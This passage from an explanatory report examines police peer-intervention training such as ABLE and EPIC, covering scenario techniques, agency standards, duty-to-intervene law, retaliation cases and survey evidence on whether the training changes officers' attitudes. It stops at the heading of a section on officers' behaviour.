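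ABLE also advises officers, when intervening, to point out a colleague's behavior as though they are sure it is "just a mistake". The colleague can then stop without admitting that he was about to commit a crime.

The worry is that officers will start to think of abuse in the same soft terms. In one example from Lane's article, the instructors showed a video of Scott Krause, a Milwaukee sheriff's deputy, repeatedly punching a handcuffed man in the face in the back of a police car. They then told the class that Krause had recently returned from a tour in Iraq and learned that his wife was leaving him. Those circumstances may help explain the beating, and a colleague who knew about them might have kept him off the street. Hearing about them also moves the class's sympathy from the man in handcuffs to the deputy, who went to prison for 18 months.

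The New Orleans Police Department's *Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC) Peer Intervention Program* has a similar problem. One slide warns that covering up for a colleague changes the public's perception "from a mistake by one officer into corruption by several officers". But the "mistake" may have been a beating, which is a crime whether or not anyone covers it up.

The courses include some discussion of victims. Baltimore's instructors ask whether bias played a part in the treatment of Floyd and King. In another scenario, an officer is about to clear three people from a street corner, and the class discusses whether she would have treated white people in suits the same way. But Aronie and Lopez suggested that officers hear from victims of excessive force, and Baltimore's schedule has no session for that.

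On balance, the soft wording is justified in the seconds before a punch, when the only aim is to get a colleague to stop. It is much harder to defend afterwards, when officers need to recognize a beating as misconduct and report it. Neither course teaches officers when to stop calling a colleague's violence a mistake.

### A sergeant and a handcuffed man

In one of Baltimore's scenarios, two longtime partners arrest a man for domestic violence. He curses at one of them, threatens to make false complaints and finally spits in his face. The officer raises his hand as if to strike. A harder version of the scenario involves a change of rank.

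Suppose the angry officer is a sergeant and the man is already in handcuffs. The sergeant's colleague, Diaz, graduated from the academy a year ago. Another officer, Kim, is waiting by the police wagon.

Diaz hears the sergeant's voice rise as they walk the handcuffed man toward the wagon. This is her best chance to intervene, because nobody has done anything wrong yet. She tries to distract him by saying, "Sarge, could you call this in? I'll walk him over." If the sergeant agrees, the intervention is finished, and the man may not realize it happened.

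But the sergeant says, "I've got him." Diaz probes by asking him to agree to a plan: "How about Kim and I load him while you talk to the witness?" The sergeant snaps that he doesn't need help, so she moves to an alert and names what she sees: "Sarge, he's trying to wind you up, and it's working."

The sergeant now pulls rank and asks whether she is telling him how to do his job. Many real interventions would probably end here. The 2024 refresher has a similar role play between a trainee and a short-tempered training officer. The guide warns instructors that some classes will say it could never happen at their agency, and answers that practicing makes it more likely.

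Diaz has ways to avoid an argument about who is in charge. She can use the agreed code word or remind the sergeant that he told the squad to speak up. Baltimore's instructors also suggest pointing to policy or to a camera that is recording, which makes the objection less personal. She can also bring in Kim by saying, "Kim, take his other arm." The sergeant would then have to overrule two officers.

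If the sergeant keeps hold of the man and starts threatening him, Diaz should challenge him: "He's in cuffs, Sarge. If you hit him, you could lose your job and go to prison. Step back and let us take him." This tells the sergeant what he risks and what to do instead. He may answer, "Fine, get him out of my sight." Diaz can accept a bad-tempered yes because she doesn't need to win the argument.

Then the man spits, and the sergeant raises his hand. There is no time to talk, so Diaz shouts "Stop!", gets between them and pushes the sergeant back while Kim moves the man into the wagon. If she had arrived only at this moment, she should have done the same, without first asking questions or giving warnings. If the sergeant has already landed a punch and is still swinging, she and Kim have to pull him off the man, using no more force than necessary. The officer in Baltimore's training video tried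 to intervene gradually, and the suspect suffered because of the delay.

Afterwards, Diaz has to decide whether there is anything to report. Baltimore requires officers to report misconduct that occurred, but they have nothing to report if an intervention prevented it. Diaz would clearly have to report a punch, but it is less clear whether she must report a raised hand. The lesson plan tells officers who are unsure to talk to their supervisor. Diaz's supervisor is the man who raised his hand, so she would have to go to someone else, and she may be working for him again the next day.

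## What rules and protections stand behind an officer who steps in?

If Diaz's department belongs to ABLE, it has promised to protect her from the sergeant. Georgetown provides its free instructor training only to agencies that accept certain conditions, one of which forbids retaliation against an officer who intervenes. The law also supports her stepping in, because federal courts began holding officers responsible for one another's violence in 1972. How much the promise or the law helps her depends on who enforces it.

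### What an agency promises

Georgetown Law's *ABLE Program Standards*, updated in August 2022, require an agency to apply with four letters of support. One comes from its own chief or sheriff, one from the mayor or other head of the local government, and two from independent community groups, which vouch that the agency sincerely wants to improve. Georgetown Law says these groups have included local chapters of the NAACP and the Urban League, universities, churches and museums. The agency must update each letter writer at least once a year. When the chief leaves, the successor must write a new letter, which makes it a little harder for the program to lapse unnoticed.

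Every officer and recruit has to take the eight-hour course and a yearly two-hour refresher. At least two certified instructors teach each class of no more than 25 to 30 people. The agency can't change the content or shorten the course without written permission. The agency also appoints a coordinator to run and promote the program, surveys its officers before and after the training, and gives all staff free or low-cost access to licensed mental health professionals.

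The agency also has to write three rules into its policies:

- It bans retaliation against interveners, including ostracism, and investigates every apparent case.
- It investigates every apparent failure to intervene.
- It recognizes a successful intervention as a possible reason for leniency in any discipline that follows.

The leniency rule resembles one in New Orleans. Aronie and Lopez explain that internal affairs there must count a successful intervention in favor of the officer who was stopped. The drawback is that this officer gets credit for a colleague's courage. If Diaz pushes the sergeant back after his first punch, he could ask for a lighter penalty because she prevented the second. Reserving leniency for officers who back down when a colleague challenges them would be fairer and would also give officers a reason to accept the intervention.

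An agency that joins ABLE agrees to investigate officers who stood by. This is a bigger departure from EPIC, which added no new obligations, and it is close to what the New Orleans officers feared. Georgetown still tells agencies that ABLE is not a disciplinary program, which is true of the course itself. Requiring these investigations is still sensible, because if an agency punished nobody for watching, an officer worried about his career would usually be safer doing nothing.

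Agencies certify for themselves that they meet the conditions, and Georgetown does not evaluate or certify whether they do. Its staff do keep in regular contact with each agency, and they may ask to see policies or interview officers. An agency that stops complying loses its place in ABLE and has to return the materials, and Georgetown notifies the community groups that supported the agency.

These penalties can apply only if someone discovers the breach. Information about retaliation is most likely to come from the agency accused of it, which also investigates the complaint. When Boston announced in 2020 that it would adopt EPIC, Jamarhl Crawford of the campaign group Mass Police Reform asked who would make sure the city's police reforms happened. BINJ, a nonprofit newsroom in Boston, quotes him in *Is Peer Intervention for Cops an EPIC Fail in the Making?* ABLE relies partly on the community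 groups for this oversight. They get a yearly update and the coordinator's name, but the standards give them no right to see discipline records or talk to officers.

### Should officers report an intervention?

Because ABLE leaves each agency's reporting rules as they were, an intervention doesn't in itself make an incident reportable.

Aronie and Lopez write that departments had tried for years to break the code of silence with ethics training, discipline and rewards, with only modest success. EPIC's designers tried to work around it. An officer who stops a colleague in time doesn't have to choose between losing his colleagues' trust and protecting someone who broke the law. If the program then required him to file a report, he would face that choice again.

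The objection is that quiet corrections can hide a dangerous officer. Suppose Diaz's sergeant has lost his temper four times this year, and each time a different officer has calmed him down. Nobody got hurt, so nobody wrote anything down, and the department doesn't know about any of these four warnings. Each of the four officers assumes the sergeant was having a bad night. The fifth time he loses his temper, he is working with a recruit who freezes and doesn't step in.

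Aronie answered in the BINJ article that most departments would take notice of even a single intervention. That isn't convincing, because a department can't take notice of something it never hears about. Aronie and Lopez themselves explain that they can't measure EPIC by counting reported interventions, because when one succeeds there is nothing to report. His stronger argument is that a new reporting requirement might discourage officers from stepping in at all. The department still wouldn't get its four warnings, and four people might have been hurt too.

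Losing the information is probably acceptable when the intervention was a joke or a hand on the shoulder. It is much harder to justify when an officer had to drag a colleague away from someone, even if no blow landed. New Orleans has a partial remedy that doesn't depend on officers informing on each other. Its supervisors look for successful interventions when they review body-camera footage, to find out whether EPIC works. The same review could identify an officer whom colleagues keep having to stop.

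Matthew Nesvet, an anthropologist who worked as a consent decree auditor inside the New Orleans department in 2016 and 2017, is far more critical, though he did not study EPIC while he was there. He told BINJ that departments stress that these programs are not about accountability or punishment because departments want them that way. He also objected that Aronie's law firm had a multimillion-dollar contract to reform the New Orleans police.

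Nesvet's most important point is that a lone officer could not refuse an order to stop and frisk children in a particular neighborhood, or to move homeless people along because local businesses want them gone. Peer intervention works when an officer is breaking a rule that his department says it supports, but it offers little help when the department has ordered the harm.

### The duty to intervene in federal law

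A duty to intervene, set by law or department policy, requires an officer to try to stop another officer's unlawful conduct. The leading case began in June 1968, when an off-duty policeman and another man shot at each other in a Chicago bar and a bullet hit a customer, Thomas Byrd, in the thigh. Byrd testified that officers who came to the scene dragged him from a telephone booth into a back room, where about a dozen of them surrounded him and he was beaten until he was barely conscious. He couldn't say who had beaten him. The officers denied his account, and the trial judge ruled for all of them without letting the jury decide.

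In *Byrd v. Brishke* (1972), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a police officer may not stand by while others "summarily punish a third person in his presence". It ordered a new trial for a sergeant and two officers whom the testimony placed in the room. The court applied the rule to ordinary officers as well as supervisors, reasoning that all have a duty to enforce the law and keep the peace.

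Under *Byrd*, a victim can sue an officer who was there and could have stopped the beating, even if he can't identify who kicked him. This helps because a man on the floor with a dozen officers around him often can't see who is kicking him, and the code of silence makes it unlikely that any of them will tell him.

Such lawsuits rely on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. Every federal appeals circuit now recognizes the duty to intervene, according to Aronie and Lopez. Police Chief Magazine's *Officers’ Duty to Intervene* reviewed the federal decisions of 2023 and found that the principles of *Byrd* still applied. The duty clearly covers excessive force, but courts have disagreed about whether it extends to unlawful arrests and searches.

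Neither low rank nor inexperience excuses an officer from the duty to intervene. Nahmod Law's *The George Floyd Case and Section 1983* (2020), an article on a legal scholar's blog, describes a 1981 decision that applied the duty to a subordinate who had failed to stop his superior. Lawyers for officers charged over Floyd's death argued that rookies deserved more leeway, but the Law Enforcement Action Partnership (2022), a group of criminal justice professionals, found no support for a lighter standard in the civil cases. Diaz, a year out of the academy, therefore has the same duty as a veteran.

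An officer is liable for failing to stop another officer's violation only if he knew or had reason to know about it and had a "realistic opportunity" to prevent it. In a 2015 case, an officer had just handcuffed a man when a second officer ran up and kicked the man in the head once, without warning. The court held that the first officer was not liable. By contrast, *Police Policing Police* (Kaufman, 2023), a law professor's survey of the duty to intervene, cites a 2016 case in which an appeals court refused to rule that an assault of less than 20 seconds was automatically too short for other officers to stop. A jury decides whether an officer had a realistic opportunity to intervene, unless the answer is obvious.

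If the sergeant had punched the handcuffed man without warning, Diaz would probably not be liable for the first blow. In the scenario, however, she has heard the sergeant's voice rising and seen him raise his hand, so a jury could decide that she had time to act. Courts can also consider parts of an incident separately, so an officer who watches five more punches may be liable for those even if nobody could have prevented the first.

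Victims can sue cities for failing to train officers in the duty to intervene, which gives cities their own reason to take the duty seriously. But a successful lawsuit compensates someone after a beating and does nothing for an officer whose colleagues retaliate against her for preventing one.

### When standing by is a federal crime

Criminal liability is much narrower. Section 242 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for officials to willfully violate someone's constitutional rights. According to the Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Misconduct*, prosecutors can charge an officer who stood by if he knew about the violation, had an opportunity to intervene and chose not to. They also have to prove that he knew what he was doing was wrong and did it anyway, so fear, mistakes and poor judgment are not enough.

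The willfulness requirement excludes many of the bystanders psychologists describe. An officer who misreads the situation has not acted willfully, and it would be hard to convict one who assumed somebody else would step in. The Law Enforcement Action Partnership points out that willfulness is hard to prove even when an officer has hurt someone, and seems harder still when he did nothing.

Federal prosecutors won convictions on this theory after Floyd's murder, but the case drew an objection from the right. National Review's *The DOJ’s George Floyd Case Stretches the Statute* (2022) argued that neither Section 242 nor the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable force, mentions failures to act. It added that doing nothing is more ambiguous than doing something, so a law that punishes inaction should state clearly when an officer has to act.

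A clearer statute would be better, but by 2020 courts had recognized the duty to intervene for almost half a century. Aronie and Lopez cite a 1993 federal case in support of criminal liability for officers who fail to intervene. Prosecutors must also prove willfulness, which gives some protection to an officer who didn't know what the law required.

### What states have added since 2020

By June 2022, Kaufman counted 21 states and three cities with laws requiring officers to intervene, and only California's predated Floyd's murder. Kaufman's online database, *Officer Duty to Intervene Laws*, still lists 24 laws, though others may have passed since. The laws differ in what they require of officers, as these six examples from Kaufman's article show.

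| Place | Force that triggers the duty | When the law excuses an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Force beyond what state law permits | No exception for danger or lack of opportunity |
| Massachusetts | Force that is unnecessary or unreasonable | Intervening would cause imminent harm to the officer or another identifiable person |
| Minnesota | Force that is unlawful or unreasonable | The officer is unable to intervene either physically or verbally |
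| Nevada | Unjustified force that the officer saw or should have seen | Intervening would not be safe |
| Pittsburgh | Unreasonable force | There is no realistic chance to intervene, or doing so could physically endanger anyone involved |
| Vermont | Chokeholds only | No exception for danger or lack of opportunity |

Kaufman considers all 24 laws defective. Vermont's would not have required anyone to save Floyd, because Derek Chauvin knelt on his neck rather than using a chokehold. Almost none specify how officers should intervene, and some require only an attempt, which a half-hearted "come on, man" might satisfy.

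Kaufman also argues that danger to the officer should not excuse a failure to intervene, since police have weapons, body armor and training, and chose a dangerous job. This is persuasive in most cases, because the danger may come from the violent colleague himself, and a broad safety exception would excuse officers from intervening when a colleague most needs to be stopped.

Kaufman wants Congress and every state to make it a crime for an officer to stand by. This might push some officers to act, but it could also strengthen the code of silence. An officer who watched a beating and later wanted to tell the truth about it would have to confess to his own crime. Enforcement is also doubtful. Kaufman notes that authorities seldom, if ever, enforce similar laws requiring members of the public to help a victim or report a crime. After Colorado passed its police reform law, the council of Greenwood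 Village, a Denver suburb, resolved to cover its officers' liability under it.

These laws may do more good before an incident than after one. Diaz can tell the sergeant, "You know I have to stop you, it's the law." That sounds less like a personal challenge, and it gives her a reason her other colleagues may accept.

The laws do less to protect Diaz afterwards. *Legal Duties and Liabilities*, a National Conference of State Legislatures database, covers the early laws as of November 2020, when nine states had laws addressing the duty to intervene. Seven of the nine also required officers to report what they had seen, but only a few protected interveners from retaliation. In the seven states with reporting requirements, Diaz would have a legal duty to report the sergeant, whatever her department's policy.

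### Who has to stop a federal agent?

In 2025 and 2026, federal immigration operations raised a question that lawmakers had barely considered when they wrote these laws. Immigration officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of the Use of Force by Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Many residents thought agents were also using excessive force on protesters. The people who might have stopped them were other federal agents and the local police.

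The rules for federal agents are patchy. In 2022 the Justice Department ordered its agents to intervene when they see excessive force (ADN America, *Justice Department broadens policy on agents intervening*, 2022). That order doesn't cover Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the Border Patrol, which belong to the Department of Homeland Security. A Senate bill, the *Stop Excessive Force in Immigration Act*, would give all federal immigration officers a statutory duty to intervene. Section 1983 is of little use against federal agents because it is aimed at state and local officials.

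Section 242 covers federal agents, but only the Justice Department can bring charges under it. Just Security, a law and policy site, has criticized the department for failing to address apparent excessive force by immigration agents. *Trump’s DOJ Blocked Serious ICE Shooting Charge* (Rose and Mannix, 2026) reported that senior officials stopped a federal prosecutor from bringing civil rights charges against Christian Castro, an ICE agent accused of shooting a Venezuelan immigrant in Minneapolis and then lying about it. They allowed only charges of making false statements. Law360's *After ICE Agent Federally Indicted, Minn. Officials Plan Arrest* reported that, in what appears to be the same case, county prosecutors prepared to arrest the agent for assault under state law. The department is very unlikely to bring a civil rights charge against an agent for failing to intervene if it won't bring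 one against an agent accused of an unlawful shooting.

In December 2025 Brian O'Hara, then the Minneapolis police chief, said that his officers could lose their jobs if they saw federal agents use excessive force and failed to intervene. After the 12-week federal operation, he told the city council that there had been no incident in which Minnesota law would have made it possible for his officers to step in. Several council members were incredulous, and one spoke of "countless incidents". Winter's *Minneapolis council members press chief on why police didn't do more* describes the hearing.

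By O'Hara's account, his department accepted the duty to intervene in principle but never acted on it, partly because its officers were rarely at the scene. A city ordinance bars them from helping with immigration enforcement, so the department kept them away unless there was violence, serious property damage or a threat to life. If a duty to intervene applies only to officers who see the harm, a department can avoid it by keeping them away. O'Hara also said he fully expected federal agents to arrest any officer who intervened. Mary Moriarty, the county attorney, had told local police chiefs that their officers could lawfully intervene and even arrest federal agents.

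Colorado's law could put an officer in an even worse position. Bender (2026), a lawyer for the Colorado Municipal League, writes in her column *A duty to intervene in federal agents' actions?* that an officer there commits a misdemeanor by failing to stop excessive force by another "peace officer". It is unclear whether that term includes a federal agent. If it does, an officer who stands by could face state charges and lose his law enforcement license. But an officer who uses force against the agent could face federal charges for assaulting or impeding the agent. Bender thinks a court could reasonably avoid the conflict by reading the law to cover only Colorado officers. In February 2026, she still described the problem as hypothetical.

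Training can't resolve that conflict, because an officer with perfect technique and moral courage could still not know which choice was a crime.

### What happens to officers who step in

In 2006 Cariol Horne, a police officer in Buffalo, New York, saw a colleague using a chokehold on an unarmed man in handcuffs. She told him to stop and then physically intervened. According to Kaufman, the department fired her for intervening, a few months short of the 20 years of service she needed for a pension.

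Federal courts already required officers to intervene as Horne did, and the appeals court that covers New York had recognized that duty by 1988. But the duty only made it possible to sue an officer who stood by, and didn't stop a police department from firing one who stepped in.

Horne fought the dismissal in court and from 2016 campaigned for a law to protect others. Both efforts gained support after Floyd's murder. Cariol's Law, which Buffalo enacted in October 2020, requires officers to intervene when they see a colleague using clearly unreasonable force and have a realistic opportunity to stop it. In April 2021, 15 years after the arrest, a judge ruled that Horne should get back pay and her pension. The ruling vindicated her, but an officer deciding whether to step in would also notice how long it took.

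Retaliation can also be immediate. In Sunrise, Florida, in November 2021, a sergeant leaned into a patrol car and threatened a handcuffed man with pepper spray. A much younger officer pulled him back by his belt. This ended the threat to the man, but the sergeant turned around, seized her by the throat and pushed her against another car. A body camera recorded it, her chief publicly praised her, and prosecutors later charged the sergeant.

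Horne's department treated her as the problem, while the chief in Sunrise backed his officer. It probably helped the Sunrise officer that the incident was on video and came 18 months after Floyd's murder. Without video, an officer whose sergeant grabs her has a much weaker case.

Aronie and Lopez cite news reports of another case, in Bogota, New Jersey. An officer went to help a young man whom other officers were beating, and by 2012 she was facing dismissal. In 2016 the borough reportedly agreed to a $2.2 million settlement with her.

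Three cases can't show how common retaliation is. Aronie and Lopez consider the fear of it rational but give no rate. Well-known cases overrepresent officers who lost their jobs and sued, and they leave out officers whose colleagues stopped talking to them, as well as those whose partners thanked them.

To calculate a rate of retaliation, researchers would also need to know how many officers intervene, and few departments record that. Kaufman cites a rare official review of missed opportunities to intervene, in which New York City investigators examined 179 confirmed allegations of excessive or unnecessary force between 2010 and 2014. In a substantial number of them, another officer was present and might have prevented the force, but officers intervened in very few. The review covered only incidents in which an officer used improper force, so it missed every intervention that fully succeeded.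 Even so, it suggests that retaliation against interveners could look rare in official records simply because so few officers had tried to intervene.

Ostracism, unlike firing, usually leaves no paper trail that a judge can examine. ABLE's policy forbids both, but an investigator would struggle to prove that officers took an extra two minutes to answer Diaz's call for backup because of what she did to the sergeant. A department can show its support more clearly by rewarding officers who intervene. Baltimore created a Peer Intervention Medal in August 2021 for officers who prevent misconduct that would have seriously injured or killed someone. A medal can't make the other officers answer a radio call faster, but by awarding one, the department tells them that it won't treat the intervener as a traitor.

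## Does the training change what officers believe and intend?

Officers like peer-intervention training, and by the end of the course their attitudes move slightly in the direction the instructors want. Whether the change lasts is much less certain. Researchers have surveyed officers in Baltimore, recruits in North Carolina, one city department in the mid-Atlantic region and police throughout New Jersey. The New Jersey surveys supplied by far the most data.

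An officer may stand by because he doesn't know how to step in or because he fears retaliation from colleagues. A survey can show whether a day of training changes these beliefs, but not whether he would then intervene.

### What officers say when the course ends

The Police Foundation's *Do something. Do the right thing* (2021) reports on a survey given to Baltimore officers right after they completed EPIC. Of the 2,029 officers who completed the training, 1,753 gave usable answers. Eighty-two percent said they were more likely to intervene. They were more confident about stopping a peer (86 percent) than a supervisor (79 percent), and 70 percent expected a supervising officer to support them if they stepped in. *The Impact of Active Bystander Training on Officer Confidence* (Taniguchi, Vovak and colleagues, 2022), a journal article on the same survey, reports that officers also pointed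 to supervisors as the biggest difficulty in their written comments.

Some questions came close to measuring moral courage. Seventy percent of the officers said they would take on an ethical challenge even if they might suffer for it, but only 42 percent said they would raise a moral issue if doing so put themselves or others in jeopardy. The lower figure is hard to interpret because an officer could say no out of concern for other people rather than fear.

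The main weakness of the Baltimore survey is that nobody surveyed the officers before the course. An officer who was already willing to confront a colleague would have given the same answers without any training. The 82 percent figure relies on officers' own estimates of how much they had changed, and people are poor judges of that.

New Jersey's officers were just as positive, although they had to attend. In December 2020 the state's attorney general announced that every officer would have to take ABLE and ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics), a 12-hour course in calming volatile encounters. By April 2023, 29,474 officers had completed ABLE, about 95 percent of the state's officers. For *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey*, Isaza, Motz and colleagues (2025) collected 15,142 surveys immediately before the ABLE course and 12,623 immediately after.

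Afterwards, 88 percent of officers were satisfied with the course, 87 percent said it had taught them something new and 85 percent would recommend it. But only 10 percent wanted a longer course, while 30 percent wanted a shorter one. In Baltimore, many of the officers who wrote comments asked for more training and more practice scenarios, though those who write comments may be more interested than most.

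At least 86 percent of the New Jersey officers also felt confident in each of seven skills from the course, including PACT and the three Ds, and fewer than 1 percent lacked confidence in any given skill. That confidence is suspiciously high, since most of them had learned the method that day and practiced it only a few times in a classroom. They were probably reporting that they understood PACT, which is easier than using it with an angry sergeant.

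### How far attitudes moved in New Jersey

Officers can be satisfied with a course without changing their minds. To test whether their views had changed, Isaza and colleagues compared officers' answers from before and after the course on three scales. Each scale adds up an officer's answers to a set of five-point questions.

The longest scale has 21 questions about intervening, such as whether officers would be comfortable stopping someone of higher rank or being stopped themselves. Another has 14 questions about misconduct, mistakes and officers' health, including whether officers are responsible for preventing a colleague's improper search or arrest. The third covers how likely *other* officers in the agency would be to intervene, and whether anyone who did would suffer for it. Higher scores mean closer agreement with what ABLE teaches.

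| Scale | Possible scores | Average before | Average after | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes toward intervening | 21 to 105 | 82.11 | 84.75 | 0.25 |
| Perceptions of misconduct | 14 to 70 | 57.45 | 59.34 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood that others would intervene | 7 to 35 | 27.80 | 28.62 | 0.16 |

The last column compares each change with the standard deviation, which measures how much officers differ from one another. I calculated the standard deviation from the published figures by multiplying the standard error of each average by the square root of the number of officers. For attitudes toward intervening, it was 0.09 × √14,151, or about 10.7 points, before the course and 0.10 × √11,781, or about 10.9 points, after it. The average rose by 2.64 points, about a quarter of either figure.

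This change is small, equivalent to each officer moving up one step on two or three of the 21 questions. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer from the group surveyed after training would outscore one from the group surveyed before it about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the training had no effect.

Isaza and colleagues describe the shifts as "small but statistically significant", which fits the numbers better than their statement elsewhere in the report that the findings suggest the training "can greatly impact officer attitudes".

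A result is statistically significant when a difference that large would rarely arise by chance if nothing had changed. With enough people, even a trivial difference is significant, because chance variations largely cancel out in a big average. In New Jersey, the margin of error was so narrow that a change of about 0.3 points on the 21-question scale would have been significant. The actual change was 2.64 points, which would not have been significant if the researchers had surveyed only 100 officers before the training and 100 after.

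A statistically significant change can be very small. When officers rated their agreement that all officers have a responsibility to prevent colleagues from using excessive force, the average rose from 4.56 to 4.57 out of 5. That increase was significant on the standard test, but not on a second test that makes fewer assumptions about how the answers are distributed.

A small average change could still justify a day's training, because it may reflect a large change in a few officers, and a department needs only one person at the scene to step in. But Isaza and colleagues don't report how many officers changed a lot and how many didn't change at all.

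### Officers gained confidence but still expected a cost

Some beliefs also changed more than others, which the average doesn't show. Officers became more confident in their own ability, but their expectations of how colleagues would treat them hardly changed.

| Statement | Average agreement before (1 to 5) | Average agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| I have the skills to intervene in a colleague's misconduct | 4.07 | 4.29 |
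| I would be comfortable intervening with someone of higher rank | 3.84 | 4.08 |
| My colleagues will respect me if I intervene | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Intervening might make my colleagues angry with me | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Intervening might cost me friendships | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Worry about being shunned would stop me from telling an officer he was doing wrong | 2.05 | 2.09 |

The answers about rank are the most encouraging. Before the course, officers were less comfortable intervening with a superior than with someone of their own rank. The gap was about a third smaller afterward, down from 0.38 points to 0.26.

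Officers' answers about friendships did not change. Isaza and colleagues write that every significant change on this scale went in the intended direction, but the answer about being shunned rose slightly, which is the wrong direction. Although that rise disappeared in the second statistical test, eight hours of training did not reduce the worry.

This makes sense, because a course can teach an officer what to say to a colleague, but he will learn whether he'll lose friends for saying it only by watching what happens to people who try. If the aim is moral courage, an officer who is more confident but still expects to suffer for intervening may be what the course should produce. But his confidence may also give way when he faces the consequences, and the survey can't show whether it will.

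Both before and after the course, most officers said that fear of being shunned would not stop them from intervening. Many of them may be right, but the seizure experiment showed that people can be wrong about what keeps them from acting.

Attitudes toward intervening differed much more between agencies than they changed with the course. After training, Jersey City officers averaged 89.44 and state troopers averaged 80.09, a gap more than three times the average change from before to after. The researchers compared these agencies only on their scores after the course, so the troopers may have arrived with less favorable views or learned less from it. Officers with less than ten years on the job also scored higher than veterans, 86.72 against 84.46, which is a problem for the program because the veterans train the recruits.

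### Reasons to doubt the before-and-after results

Officers in New Jersey took a survey in the classroom, spent eight hours learning which answers the instructors considered right, and then answered many of the same questions again. The survey asked for their badge numbers so that researchers could match each officer's two sets of answers. These conditions strongly encouraged officers to write what they thought they were supposed to write. The researchers also developed the survey with Georgetown and based some questions on the course, so a higher score may mean only that an officer remembered the lesson.

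Officers' answers about friendships and shunning did not change, which is some evidence against this suspicion. An officer who only wanted to please would presumably have given better answers to those questions too.

The two groups of officers were also not identical. The response rate fell from 53 percent before the course to 44 percent after it. If officers who disliked the training were more likely to skip the second survey, the average would have risen even if no one changed his mind. Isaza and colleagues could confidently match fewer than half of the respondents across the two surveys, because many gave incomplete or inconsistent details, so their main results treat the surveys as separate groups. The results were largely the same for the officers they could match, so the missing officers probably don't account for the whole change, but the views of those who never answered remain unknown.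 The National Policing Institute's *Understanding the Impact of Statewide Use of Force Training*, a summary of the research, calls the responses representative of New Jersey officers, which is too confident when about half of those trained did not take part.

High scores before the course may have hidden some of its effect. Before training, 95.1 percent of officers agreed that they had a responsibility to prevent colleagues from using excessive force, which left little room for an increase, and 95.5 percent agreed afterwards. This explanation works less well for the 21-question scale, where the average officer started 23 points below the maximum.

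New Jersey also had no control group, because the state trained everyone. This matters less for surveys taken before and after training on the same day, since little else could have changed officers' views in between. But a control group that spent the day in an ordinary ethics class would have shown how much of the change came from ABLE's content and how much came from discussing misconduct all day and answering the same questions twice.

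The North Carolina research comes closest to that comparison. Raines and Merenda (2023), in *Evaluating implementation of the EPIC peer bystander intervention program*, surveyed recruits there as the state's basic training switched from an older ethics course to EPIC. They adapted a police-integrity questionnaire developed by the criminologist Carl Klockars and colleagues, which describes cases of misconduct and asks officers how they would respond. Recruits who had taken EPIC were more willing to intervene against excessive force than those who had taken the older course. The groups also differed significantly on reporting it, even though EPIC's designers took care to separate intervening from reporting.

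Both groups had just taken ethics training, so both had reason to give the approved answer. This makes the comparison more convincing than one between trained and untrained officers. However, the groups took their courses at different times and without random assignment, so they may have differed from the start. They were also recruits answering questions about hypothetical cases, and they did not yet have colleagues who could refuse to back them up.

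Random assignment would address much of this. Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project* describes an ongoing trial that assigns groups of officers to training or to a control group and surveys officers before and after. The same page acknowledges that there is little rigorous evidence of effects "beyond self-reported attitudes".

### One and two years later

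Isaza and colleagues tried to find out whether the New Jersey results lasted. They emailed follow-up surveys to officers in five counties and the Atlantic City police in early 2023, about a year after most had taken the training, and again in early 2024. Only 593 officers (8.2 percent) replied to the first survey and 213 (2.9 percent) to the second.

The people who answered the second follow-up differed from those surveyed before the course. In the same counties, the share who were patrol officers fell from 60 to 27 percent, and the share who had served for at least 20 years rose from 26 to 44 percent. The surveys were anonymous to encourage more people to answer, so researchers could not compare the same officer's answers over time.

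The follow-ups also left out the two scales that had changed most, on intervening and on misconduct, so nobody knows how long the gain of a quarter of a standard deviation lasted.

The surveys did repeat the questions about confidence. Overall confidence barely changed, averaging 30.60 out of 35 just after the course, 30.51 a year later and 30.38 after two years. Confidence in using PACT fell from 4.36 out of 5 to 4.21 and then 4.18. Officers seem to have stayed confident that they could spot a colleague in trouble but become less confident in the method they had learned for intervening, as one would expect if they seldom practiced it.

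Officers also became less enthusiastic after the course, when 86 percent had called it useful. In each follow-up, at least 70 percent still called its strategies useful, but only 64 percent in one and 55 percent in the other agreed that the training had made them more likely to intervene. Isaza and colleagues' text gives the higher figure for the first year, but their average scores were higher in the second, so they probably swapped the two figures.

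One result that improved in the five counties was the average score for how likely officers thought other officers were to intervene. It was 28.11 before the course, 29.31 a year later and 29.20 after two years. If that change is real, it could help with pluralistic ignorance, because an officer who expects his colleagues to step in has less reason to think he is alone in objecting. But the later respondents were more senior, and senior officers may have a rosier view of their agencies. New Jersey's revised use-of-force policy, which includes a duty to intervene, had also taken effect at the end of 2021. There was no control group, so over a year or two, unlike over a single day, ABLE's effect can't be separated from those of the new policy and ICAT.

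Supervisors did little to reinforce the training. Nearly half of the officers said their immediate supervisor reinforced ABLE once a month or less (49 percent in the first follow-up and 46 percent in the second), and more than a fifth said this never happened. When supervisors did bring it up, they mostly did so in conversation or in reviews after an incident, and less often at roll call. Isaza and colleagues recommend yearly refreshers and more encouragement from supervisors, but no more than 40 percent of officers in either follow-up thought they would benefit from a refresher.

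Officers' support for the program can also grow over time. Pelfrey (2024), in *Sergeant Coffee Needs You*, surveyed officers in one city department very early in its adoption of ABLE and again about a year later, and held focus groups with officers and supervisors. The title is a code phrase for telling an officer to step aside and let a colleague take over. Officers strongly resisted the program at first, but support was significantly higher a year later.

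By then, 65 percent of participants thought their agency needed an officer intervention program, according to *How William Pelfrey and the ABLE program are transforming officer intervention*, an article from the Wilder School at VCU, Pelfrey's university. Pelfrey thinks officers imagined the worst when they heard about intervention in the abstract and changed their minds after seeing it used. About 98 percent of the department had taken the training, so officers had many chances to see an intervention.

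This fits the New Jersey answers about friendships, since watching colleagues intervene without being punished could change expectations that a lecture leaves unchanged. But the 65 percent is only 49 people, out of about 75 who answered the question. The study covers a single department and has no comparison group, so it can't rule out other reasons for the change, such as pressure from commanders or the departure of the program's strongest opponents. Officers also told Pelfrey that they were intervening more often, but a claim about their conduct needs stronger evidence than a survey.

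## Does the training change what officers do?

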